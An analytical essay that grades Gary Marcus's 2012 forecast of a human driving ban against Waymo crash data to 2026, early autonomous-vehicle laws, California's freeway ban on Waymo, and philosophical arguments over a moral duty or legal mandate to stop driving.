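# Gary Marcus's 2012 forecast that human driving may become illegal

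## What Marcus predicted in 2012

"Moral Machines" is a short essay by the American psychologist Gary Marcus, which *The New Yorker* published on its website in November 2012. Marcus predicted that within two or three decades self-driving cars would be so much safer than human drivers that the law might forbid people to drive, and that anyone who drove anyway would be doing wrong. He used the forecast to support his main argument, that engineers would soon have to build some kind of ethics into machines, a problem studied in the field of machine ethics.

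Marcus was then a professor of psychology at New York University, known for his research on how children learn language. He had not yet founded his first AI company, so he made the forecast as an informed outsider to the self-driving car industry. The archived copy of his essay is dated 24 November 2012 and runs to under 1,300 words, of which the forecast takes up a few sentences. Three days later, *How Do We Program Moral Machines?* (nicholast, 2012), a post on the technology forum Slashdot, quoted the central sentences of the forecast and drew some 600 comments.

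Marcus's piece was too short for definitions or figures. Anyone checking the forecast has to supply them, starting with a definition of a self-driving car.

### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Marcus had driverless cars in mind, not the driver assistance found in many new cars. Driver assistance can steer and brake on a highway, but a person must watch the road and remains the driver. A driverless car does all the driving within a set area and set conditions, with no person at the wheel. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, puts this driver assistance at level 2 ("You drive, you monitor") and a driverless car at level 4 ("system drives, you ride"). A level 5 car could do the same on all roads and in all conditions.

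Level 2 and level 4 differ in who is responsible, and only indirectly in how good the software is. The levels come from an engineering standard, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which still counts a person who stops watching the road while an assistance feature is running as the driver, though one who is neglecting the task. NHTSA tells American car buyers that every vehicle now on sale to them needs the driver's full attention at all times, and the driverless cars that exist belong to fleets.

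Marcus did not have this vocabulary, because SAE first issued its scale in January 2014. He wrote of "automated driving", and the context makes clear that he meant cars that do all the driving. If everyone instead owned a car with excellent driver assistance, the world would be safer, but a ban on human driving would make no sense because people would still be driving.

### What "street-legal in three states" meant

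The essay started from the fact that Google's cars were already "street-legal in three states" (California, Florida and Nevada). These cars had people behind the wheel, though a reader could easily picture them empty. One commenter on the Slashdot thread wrote that Google was running cars without human drivers in several states, and another corrected the mistake.

Google's *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels*, a blog post from August 2012, describes about a dozen cars on the road at any given time and more than 300,000 miles of testing without an accident under computer control. Google's staff had been riding in pairs and would soon start using the cars alone, for trips such as commuting, but they would stay in the driver's seat and take back control if needed. The team still had to master snow-covered roads and temporary construction signals. The accident-free record is encouraging,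 but it reflects both the software and an attentive employee, and Google did not say in the post how often the employee had taken over.

The three states' rules generally required a person who could take over during tests. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012), in force from 1 March, required a company that wanted to test to show 10,000 miles of earlier autonomous driving, post a bond of one to three million dollars depending on fleet size, and keep to locations the department had approved. Two trained people had to be in the car, one of them seated where he or she could take complete control, unless the department agreed otherwise in advance. Florida's rules were looser. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 1207* (2012), in force from 1 July, required one human operator to be present during tests on public roads, able to monitor the car and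 intervene, and required the tester to have five million dollars of insurance. The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) required a licensed driver in the driver's seat during tests, monitoring the car and ready to take over immediately. For any use beyond testing, a manufacturer would need approval under rules that the state's motor vehicle department had until January 2015 to write.

All three texts also exclude driver assistance from the definition of an autonomous vehicle. A car with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping qualifies only if it can drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Lawmakers in 2012 were therefore already making roughly the same distinction that engineers use in their scale today.

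"Street-legal" was also misleading because the cars were probably legal in far more than three states, and what was legal in those three was mostly testing with a person at the wheel. In *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (2013), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith reviewed the international, federal and state law of the time and found nothing that categorically prohibited automated driving. He wrote that the three states had mainly begun to regulate the cars rather than "legalized" them, and that in Arizona, which borders Nevada, a similar bill had failed and no special requirements applied. The statutes support his reading, since the Florida and California legislatures both formally found that their state did not then prohibit the technology. The California bill also left existing authority to operate such cars untouched until 120 days after the new rules were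 adopted.

Some of the new rules allowed for much more than the cars could yet do. Nevada's regulation already provided for a certified car whose operator was not inside it. Yet in its 2013 *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, NHTSA said it knew of no prototype that could operate on public roads without a driver in the seat, ready to take control. It thought it was too soon to conclude whether anyone could build a car that drove itself safely in all environments.

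Predictions of how long this would take varied widely. According to press reports gathered in *Notes on Autonomous Cars*, a collection of excerpts on the law and politics of the subject, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that he expected self-driving cars to be publicly available within five years. The collection also includes a report of a conference where a Stanford speaker said fully autonomous cars were two decades away. The first commenter on Slashdot thought cars would never get beyond driver assistance, because no manufacturer would accept liability for every crash its cars got into. Marcus expected the change to take longer than Brin did, but his forecast was bold because of how large a change he eventually expected.

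### Five claims in a few sentences

The forecast reads as a single thought, but it holds at least five claims, and they can come apart:

1. Machines will drive more safely than people.
2. Within two or three decades the difference will be very large.
3. By then the law may forbid people to drive their own cars.
4. Driving will be immoral even if it is still legal.
5. From that moment on, machines will have to have ethical systems.

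Marcus gave four reasons why automated cars would be safer than human drivers: no drinking, no distraction, better reflexes, and better awareness of other vehicles "via networking". He said this would happen but acknowledged that it had not happened yet, and he gave no date.

Marcus's reasons vary in strength. A computer cannot be drunk or look at its phone, so the first two hold for any driverless car, however badly it drives. They show that a machine will avoid certain human crashes, but a comparison must also count the crashes a machine might cause that a person would not. The point about reflexes is incomplete in the same way, since braking quickly helps only if the software has correctly identified what is in the road. Networking, in which cars broadcast their position and speed to one another, was a reasonable guess about engineering for its time. NHTSA also thought in 2013 that the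 highest level of automation might conceivably rely on such a link to reach its full potential. If driverless cars turn out to be safer without it, Marcus will have predicted the result correctly but been wrong about one of its causes.

Then comes the date. Within two or three decades, Marcus wrote, the difference between automated and human driving "will be so great" that two things follow. There is no "may" or "probably" about the difference itself. The first consequence does get a hedge: "you may not be legally allowed to drive your own car". The second does not. Even if you are allowed, driving would be immoral, because the risk of hurting yourself or someone else "will be far greater" than if you let the machine do it. The last claim is just as flat. Once that moment comes, ethical systems in machines will "no longer be optional". (Marcus illustrates this with a car that must choose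 whether to veer off a bridge, and he goes on to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.)

Marcus hedged only his prediction of a ban on human driving, which would be the easiest to check because a legislature would pass it publicly. He said only that a ban may happen, so if people are still driving everywhere at the end of 2042, he will not strictly have been wrong. He predicted the safety gap without a hedge and gave a date for it, so he will have been wrong if it doesn't exist by then.

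It is also the claim the others depend on. Marcus presents both the ban and the moral verdict as results of the safety gap, and he says machine ethics becomes necessary once the gap opens. If driverless cars end up only slightly safer than people, he loses his grounds for the other claims, though a government could still ban human driving for another reason, such as congestion. Even a huge safety gap would not by itself produce a law, and people could agree on the crash figures and still dispute whether human driving is immoral.

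### The window, and how to grade before it closes

Two decades from the essay's date is 24 November 2032, and three decades is 24 November 2042. By early December 2026, just over 14 years have passed, which is 70% of the shorter period and 47% of the longer one.

"Within" makes these dates deadlines, so a ban in 2029 would count in Marcus's favour. Since he offered both dates, it seems fair to hold him to the later one and to treat 2032 as the point at which a sceptic may start to question the forecast. The percentages measure only elapsed time. New technologies tend to spread slowly and then quickly, so nobody should expect 70% of the change to be visible after 70% of the time. In 2026, a grader can reasonably ask whether the preconditions for a ban have been met.

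The basic safety claim has no date, so it can be tested now. The right comparison is between cars with nobody at the wheel and human drivers on similar roads. The comparison should exclude test miles with an employee in the driver's seat, like Google's in 2012, and miles with driver assistance, because in both cases a person may have prevented a crash. Injuries and deaths should count for more than minor damage, because Marcus wrote about the risk of hurting someone.

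Marcus wrote that the gap between automated and human driving would be "so great", but he never gave a number. The phrase could mean half the crashes or a hundredth of them. His wording implies a gap big enough to make a ban thinkable and driving look reckless, which a 10% improvement would not do. He also addressed the forecast to "you", with no exceptions for people who live with snow or on farm tracks, whereas a level 4 car drives only inside its service area. A large gap in a few sunny cities would fulfil the forecast only partly at best. "You" may also be a careful, sober driver of forty-five, for whom the gap is smaller than average because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

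The legal claim is harder to grade because "may" makes it almost unfalsifiable if taken literally, and giving Marcus credit for a claim like that would be too generous. It is better to read it as meaning that a ban was probable enough to mention in a magazine, and to ask whether events have made one more or less likely than it looked in 2012. The evidence would include bills, official proposals, restrictions on particular roads, and laws that protect human driving. A human driving ban here means a rule that forbids people to drive on some or all public roads while driverless cars may still use them. A single reserved lane would technically meet this definition, but "your own car" suggests that Marcus meant something much more general. A ban that general presupposes that most people have a driverless car to ride in, so the number of places where they do is an early sign of whether one is coming.

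Data can support or undermine the premise of the moral claim, that a person who drives imposes far more risk than the machine would. Concluding from this that driving is immoral requires a moral argument. Neither the passing of a date nor an opinion poll can settle the moral question, though polls are relevant to whether a ban could pass.

The phrase "no longer be optional" makes the machine-ethics claim ambiguous. It might mean that the law will require ethical systems, that cars will not work acceptably without them, or that it would be wrong to build cars without them. An investigator could already look for evidence of the first two in regulations and in how companies design their software. Marcus also tied the claim to the point at which machines drive far better than people. If driverless cars reach that point and then carry passengers for years without anything that deserves to be called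 an ethical system, that would count against his claim, even before 2042.

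## Whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers

Marcus's first claim, that machines will drive more safely than people, already holds on city streets for Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project. Waymo is the only American operator with a record long enough to study, and its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. It is not yet known whether they are also in fewer fatal crashes. On freeways, the cars drove into construction zones so often in 2026 that California barred them.

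### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with no human driver in the car. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, it estimates a 95% reduction, but this figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo estimates 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes involving its cars, compared with 58 for human drivers. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo.

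Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash reports and official mileage figures for the counties where the cars run. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the fleet uses, leaving out freeways. Drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate by nearly half. They then weight the rate by where the fleet drives, so a dense district where crashes are common counts for more if the fleet does much of its driving there. They cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because the mileage figures are annual averages.

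The correction for unreported crashes accounts for only part of the gap. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The researchers made no correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and Waymo's cars still had 82% fewer of those.

The airbag figure also helps to answer an objection from Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon. He told David Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so there are fewer people in the car to hurt. But a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. The objection also doesn't apply to pedestrians, and crashes that injured them were down 93%.

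A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash about every 22 years at the human rate and about every 124 years at Waymo's rate. The crash might not be that person's fault, and someone else might be the one hurt. Both numbers apply only to the streets where Waymo runs, some of which are unusually dangerous. At Phoenix's rates, the interval would be about 43 years for an average driver and 149 years in a Waymo.

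### The Insurance Institute's study

Waymo chose the method behind its own figures, so an outside check is very useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit known for crash-testing new cars, published one in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers took the crash reports that driverless car companies had to file with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736 crashes. They then judged from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard, because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage.

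Waymo was the only company whose mileage the researchers could get. Its cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, based on 222 billion miles driven in the same places over the same period, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The injury crash rate was 81% lower for Waymo's cars, almost the same as Waymo's own result.

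The two comparisons agree much less closely for individual cities. In the table, the first three columns of figures come from Waymo and the last from IIHS.

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes, to June 2026 | Reduction in police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
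| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | not studied |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 68% |

The two San Francisco figures are compatible because they count different crashes. Waymo's 90% is for crashes that injured someone, while the 35% covers every crash that a person would normally report, including those that only damaged a vehicle. Minor crashes affect a driverless car's count more because its sensors are expensive, so a light impact can push the damage past the reporting threshold. The figures also cover different periods and use different benchmarks. The injury figure matters more for Marcus's claim, but the 35% shows why the 90% should not be quoted for crashes in general.

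The Institute's Austin result reflects a small sample of miles, because Waymo only began limited operation there in 2024. The company has since driven 21 million miles in the city, and its injury crash rate there is 84% below the benchmark.

Much of the remaining risk seems to come from other people's driving. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did but were rear-ended only 40% less often, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's article on the study, *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes in Waymo's data.

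Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transportation technology centre, had told Zipper in January 2026 that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis of driverless car safety. The Institute's study provides much of such an analysis, although it relies on Waymo's mileage data. The Institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but added that the federal reporting system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

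### Deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a fleet has to drive much further before anyone can tell a real difference in death rates from luck. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, reprinted the abstract of a 2016 paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which put the distance needed to demonstrate safety at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

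The lower end comes from assuming that deaths occur independently at a rate *r* per mile, so that the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). If *r* is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate when RAND published, that chance drops to 5% when *rn* reaches 3.0, at about 275 million miles. A fleet that drove that far without a death would have shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below 1.09 per 100 million miles.

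Waymo's cars have driven just short of that distance. Zipper reported that by January 2026, when they had driven 127 million miles, they had been in two fatal crashes but were not directly responsible for either. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco in which a Waymo was among the vehicles hit. Two deaths raise the distance needed to about 580 million miles, assuming that no more follow.

Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by two deaths and told Zipper that the company came out worse than the average American driver, who covers about 80 million miles per death. The arithmetic is right, but the result is weak evidence. An average driver would be expected to have 1.6 deaths over the same distance, and the difference between 1.6 and two is noise. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because the national figure counts each death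 once and divides by everybody's miles, while Raifman's method attributes the whole death to Waymo whenever one of its cars is among those involved.

The June 2026 data do not settle the question either. Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category, which includes any fatal crashes, contains about three crashes, and at the national rate about three deaths would be expected over the same distance. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports another death in August, when a car in Dallas struck a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Such a crash would count in a tally of fatal crashes, but it is very weak evidence of how well the Waymo was driving.

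Koopman thinks that about two billion miles would allow a clear comparison. If Waymo's total doubles every year, it will reach that in 2029, well before Marcus's earlier date. For now the evidence on deaths is indirect. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it and 82% when it replaced the other driver, which is encouraging, though the company ran the simulation itself.

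### The sober driver

The average human crash rate includes drunk drivers, so a lower rate doesn't prove that Waymo's cars would be safer than a careful, sober person. Waymo says that nobody knows how many miles sober or impaired drivers cover in each city, so separate crash rates can't be calculated. It tests its software's collision avoidance against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but that model doesn't produce a crash rate to compare with Waymo's.

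Insurance claims offer the closest thing to a tougher comparison. A study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million Waymo miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. The second comparison removes the advantage of a newer car but still includes drunk drivers.

Even if removing every impaired and distracted driver halved the human injury rate, to about 1.9 per million miles, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. A careful driver would have to be 82% safer than average to match Waymo, and care can only partly reduce the risk of being hit by someone else. Waymo is therefore probably still safer than most drivers, though by less than the headline figure, and nobody has measured by how much.

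### Freeways and snow

Waymo's safety figures and the Institute's both leave out freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. Liu objects more broadly that most of Waymo's miles have been on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, while people also drive on much faster roads.

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, recalled nearly 4,000 cars to correct the problem, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. Before the pause, it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

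Despite the correction, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and a video of it spread widely online. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The department's spokesman, quoted in the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. He told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the incursions had continued despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

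Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, but it also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) notes that this was the second nationwide pause of the year. Service on city streets was unaffected, and the company kept testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. To resume driverless freeway rides, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

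These incidents don't appear in crash rates because nobody crashed, but they are still evidence about risk. A person who keeps driving through roadworks is dangerous even before hitting anyone. Currently, people may drive on California's freeways but Waymo's cars may not, which is the reverse of the rule Marcus imagined.

There is even less evidence about winter weather. Waymo says the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its record nor the human benchmark includes snowy driving. Rain has also caused problems. Zipper lists driving into flood water among the mistakes that driverless cars make and people would not.

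### Remote assistance and other companies

When a Waymo cannot resolve a situation, it can contact remote staff for advice. The company says these staff supply extra information, while Zipper describes them as remote backup drivers who occasionally take the controls, some of them based as far away as the Philippines. The subject came up around a congressional hearing in February 2026, covered in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026). The German certification company TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance programme and found that it met industry standards, but Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim is incomplete without details of what she calls "human babysitting".

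Cummings has a point that the record measures the performance of the software and its remote staff together. This hardly matters to a passenger or pedestrian, since the crash rate already includes the effect of the staff's help. It matters more for Marcus's forecast, which requires the system to work for nearly everyone at once. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections, and Cummings suggested that the remote staff may have contributed. A similar failure would be far worse in a city where all the cars were driverless.

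The software also keeps changing. Koopman would restart the count after each major update, because the old software's record does not show how safe the new software is. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of its total, and that splitting the data would leave too little for statistical analysis.

Tesla and Zoox, Waymo's main American rivals, have had much smaller deployments, and an IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there was not enough data on either to draw a conclusion. The Institute identified 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox cars and 50 involving Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed, but those counts are of little use without mileage. The evidence therefore supports the safety claim only for Waymo's cars.

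### The part that networking played

The networking that Marcus expected to make cars aware of one another does not seem to have played any part. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, credited the combination of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), along with detailed maps and safeguards around the AI, but did not mention communication between cars.

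Signals between cars could hardly have done much for Waymo's safety, because most of the vehicles around a Waymo have human drivers and don't send them. Yet Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, and intersections are where a signal from an unseen car ought to be most useful. Marcus was right that driverless cars would be more aware of other traffic, but he wrongly expected that awareness to come from signals between cars.

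### Marcus's own objection

Marcus became one of the best-known sceptics of driverless cars. He objects that they handle edge cases poorly, meaning unusual situations that their training and testing did not cover well. In a 2016 interview he said that the cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with snow, rain or anything they had not seen before. A person who has never come across a parade can work out that it is best to stop and wait, but a system that has mostly memorised examples may not recognise the crowd as people. He argued that more data would help with common situations, but that there would always be uncommon ones.

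In August 2023, Marcus reprinted much of that interview in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* and said that nearly every word still applied, although snow and rain had become less of a problem. California had just allowed Cruise and Waymo to run around the clock across San Francisco. Within days, one driverless car got stuck in concrete and ten others stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. Marcus argued that no cars were truly self-driving yet, since all of them had a person either on board or watching remotely, and he called the expansion an accident "waiting to happen". He has also said that Waymo runs in a few very well-mapped cities with mostly good weather, and that it is still unclear how far its approach will generalise.

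He was right about Cruise within two months. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she landed under a Cruise car, which dragged her 20 feet to the kerb instead of stopping. General Motors closed the company in December 2024. But Waymo had received the same permission in the same month as Cruise, and Zipper, who does not admire the company, wrote that it had not been linked to a crash nearly as serious.

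Waymo's failures since then partly fit Marcus's description, because they have proved difficult to fix. After its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, the company said it had fully deployed a software correction by 17 November 2025. NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later because most of the reported incidents had come after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The construction zone failures followed the same pattern. The word "edge" fits less well, since a school bus with its lights flashing is an ordinary sight, and Liu estimates that about 95% of the situations in which driverless cars crash or give up control are routine for people.

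Marcus overestimated how much these failures would matter to overall safety. He wrote in 2023 that a passenger's safety still depended too much on "the vagaries of data". That may be true, but a driverless car can do things that no sober person would and still be several times safer than a person on average. So far, human drivers' failings have hurt far more people per mile than the strange mistakes of driverless cars.

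His objection is stronger against his own second claim, that the gap will be very large within two or three decades. The gap is arguably that large already on the city streets where Waymo runs, with between five and six times fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. But Marcus made the forecast for drivers in general, and edge cases limit where a company can safely send its cars. A few winters of data from a city with heavy snow would test the forecast better than another hundred million miles in Phoenix.

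## Whether human driving is wrong, and whether it will be banned

Marcus stated his moral claim, that driving will become wrong, in a single clause. Philosophers have since argued for it, but their argument depends on more than safety. It also requires that a driverless car be easy to get, affordable and able to make the trip. Most journeys Americans make do not yet meet those conditions. No government appears to have banned human driving or to be seriously considering a ban, and a general ban before the end of 2042 looks unlikely.

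### Why driving might become wrong

In 2017 the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard wrote that once cars drive themselves more safely than people can, "the human driver will be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", and that human driving should then be illegal. They said little to support the comparison. Vikram Bhargava and Brian Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, supply the missing steps:

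1. If two ways of achieving something are equally available, work about as well and cost about the same, a person must not choose the one that puts other people at a significantly higher risk of death or injury.
2. Driving puts other people at a significantly higher risk than riding in a driverless car does.
3. A driverless car gets people where they want to go at least as well.
4. So once driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary cars and cost about the same, it is wrong to drive.

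They defend the first step by arguing that drunk driving is wrong because the driver exposes others to extra risk that he could have avoided with little inconvenience, by waiting or by finding someone sober to drive. This argument relies on a slightly more demanding principle than the first step does, that people should accept some inconvenience for the sake of others' safety. Taking a driverless car instead of driving would usually be even less inconvenient than waiting or finding a sober driver.

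The principle doesn't oblige anyone to take the bus today, because a bus is usually slower and less flexible than a car. It doesn't rule out large SUVs in general either, because a smaller car would protect the people inside it less. It also doesn't cover danger to the driver alone. Marcus counted the risk of hurting yourself among the reasons driving would be immoral, but Bhargava and Berkey think people may take that risk if they like, for instance on a racetrack.

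Bhargava and Berkey also use the racetrack as part of their answer to people who enjoy driving. Drunk drivers would lose a pleasure too if they stayed sober, and nobody accepts that as an excuse. Bhargava and Berkey draw the unpopular conclusion that driving on public roads purely for fun is often wrong already.

### What has to be true first

Bhargava and Berkey's conclusion holds only if driverless cars are as readily available as ordinary ones, comparable in cost, comparably effective and reliable, and less dangerous to others. Marcus mentioned only the last of these conditions. It is also the only one anybody can claim to have met, and only on the city streets where Waymo operates. Bhargava and Berkey treat a risk 5 or 10% higher as significant, and Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers on those streets is far larger than that, probably even when compared with careful drivers.

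The other conditions are mostly unmet. American consumers cannot buy a driverless car. Waymo's cars carry passengers only within its service area, whereas Bhargava and Berkey have level 5 cars in mind, which could go anywhere. A taxi fare can easily exceed what a car owner pays for an extra trip, which is little more than the price of fuel.

But their test for cost applies to a particular person making a particular trip, so the conditions can be met for some people long before others. A weekend visitor to Phoenix might pay about the same for a rental car as for Waymo rides. If the argument extends to level 4 cars on trips those cars can make, that visitor arguably ought to take the Waymo now. A nurse who drives an old car to a hospital 30 miles outside the service area is doing nothing wrong. On this argument, driving would become immoral trip by trip over decades, whereas Marcus wrote as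 if it would become immoral for everyone at once.

### From a moral duty to a law

Bhargava and Berkey also favour a ban, though a milder one than Marcus imagined. They would stop the production and sale of new human-driven cars for public roads but let people keep driving the ones they have, since most could not afford to replace them at once. For as long as driverless cars cost more, they suggest tax credits for buying one, an extra tax on ordinary cars, or a government buyback of ordinary cars.

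They compare this with compulsory vaccination, which protects other people and works best when nearly everybody takes part. They cite estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of cars, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. On average, each percentage point would save 110 lives a year up to 10%, and about 300 between 50% and 90%. They also think a ban on new human-driven cars would be easier to defend than compulsory vaccination, because it would not interfere with anyone's body and passengers would face the same kind of risk they already run as drivers, at a lower level.

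The vaccination analogy has two weak points. Like Marcus, Bhargava and Berkey expect much of the growing benefit to come from cars that communicate with one another, but Waymo's cars have become much safer than human drivers without this. If communication adds little, one person's decision to keep driving does less to reduce the benefit for everyone else. Driverless cars also introduce new kinds of risk, because they make some mistakes that a sober person would not. Neither point affects the comparison with drunk driving, which is the stronger part of their case.

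### The case against a mandate

William Ratoff (2022), in *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive*, argues that the state should not require people to use driverless cars even when they are safer, affordable and widely available. He starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which he reads as saying that the state may forbid an activity only if it violates somebody's rights, and argues that driving instead of riding in a driverless car does not. He leaves open whether people have a moral duty to use driverless cars. Marcus could accept everything in the paper, because he called human driving immoral and predicted that it might become illegal but never said that a ban would be just.

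The obvious reply appeals to people's right not to be exposed to unnecessary risk, which Ratoff thinks covers only significant risks. He points out that someone who jogs on the pavement instead of using the treadmill at home might knock a stranger over, but wrongs nobody by going out.

He argues that ordinary driving falls below the threshold by comparing it with a drive for pleasure. Let *X* be the risk to others from driving a certain distance and *Y* the smaller risk from covering it in a driverless car. A person who goes for a drive instead of watching television adds a risk of *X*, because watching television endangers nobody. A person who drives to work instead of riding in a driverless car adds only *X* − *Y*. So if the pleasure drive violates no rights, the drive to work doesn't either.

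The arithmetic is right whatever the numbers are. In Waymo's cities, *X* is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and *Y* is 0.67, so the drive to work adds 82% as much risk as the pleasure drive. The disagreement is about the pleasure drive, which Ratoff thinks is obviously not wrong and Bhargava and Berkey think is often wrong. Ratoff supports his view with American figures for 2014, when 32,675 people died on the roads and vehicles covered 3,026 billion miles. He mistakenly gives this as one death for every 1.08 million miles. The correct figure is one for every 93 million, so a single drive is much safer than he thought, which helps his case.

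Ratoff also has to explain why the state may ban drunk driving. He says it adds much more risk than choosing to drive does, but he doesn't quantify either. Suppose drinking multiplies a driver's risk by four, which is roughly NHTSA's estimate for someone at the legal limit. If a driver imposes a risk of *X* when sober, driving drunk adds 3*X*. A sober driver who turns down a driverless car adds at most *X*, even if the car never crashes. Ratoff is therefore right that drunk driving is worse. But with Waymo's figures, the sober driver still adds about a quarter as much risk as the drunk one, which is hard to dismiss as trivial.

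One of Ratoff's own examples counts against him. Early motorists signalled turns by hand, and the law now requires indicator lights. He thinks this is fair because hand signals expose others to unnecessary danger. But hand signals were acceptable until something safer became standard, and a legislature could one day reason the same way about human drivers.

A government could also ignore the harm principle. The legal scholar Michael Dorf argued in 2016 that a ban would be worth having because it would save so many lives. Ratoff answers that rights outweigh the general good, so a government could not rightly confiscate 99.9% of Jeff Bezos's property just because the world would be better for it. Legislators are often less strict about the harm principle. Many places require adults to wear seat belts, which mainly protect the wearer, so the principle is a poor guide to what legislators will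 do.

### The appeal to freedom

Drivers who object to a ban often care about their autonomy and rights as well as the pleasure of driving. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, published an article calling for limits on self-driving technology to protect human autonomy and the right to drive. The Human Driving Association, which campaigns for that right, had 10,000 members by 2019, according to UnHerd (2019). Its manifesto pairs the slogan "From my cold, dead hands" with an image of a steering wheel and ends with a demand for a constitutional right to drive.

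Part of the worry is about who would control people's movements. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), an article in the Southern California Law Review, warns that a single private company could dominate the transport system and abuse its monopoly. A human driving ban would make that danger worse, because passengers who disliked the company's prices or its use of their data could no longer drive themselves. Bhargava and Berkey's racetrack would not solve this problem. It would be better to ensure that people could choose among several operators, or own a driverless car, before any ban took effect.

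*Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* takes a middle position, defending a right to drive but concluding that the harm to others justifies limiting it to non-public roads. That would satisfy hobbyists but not someone who wants to drive to work.

### The law in December 2026

No country, state or city appears to have banned human driving. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that a major city would eventually ban human drivers from a whole district. In the summer of 2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no city had considered the idea, except perhaps Singapore. He had an incentive to find one, since it would have supported his forecast.

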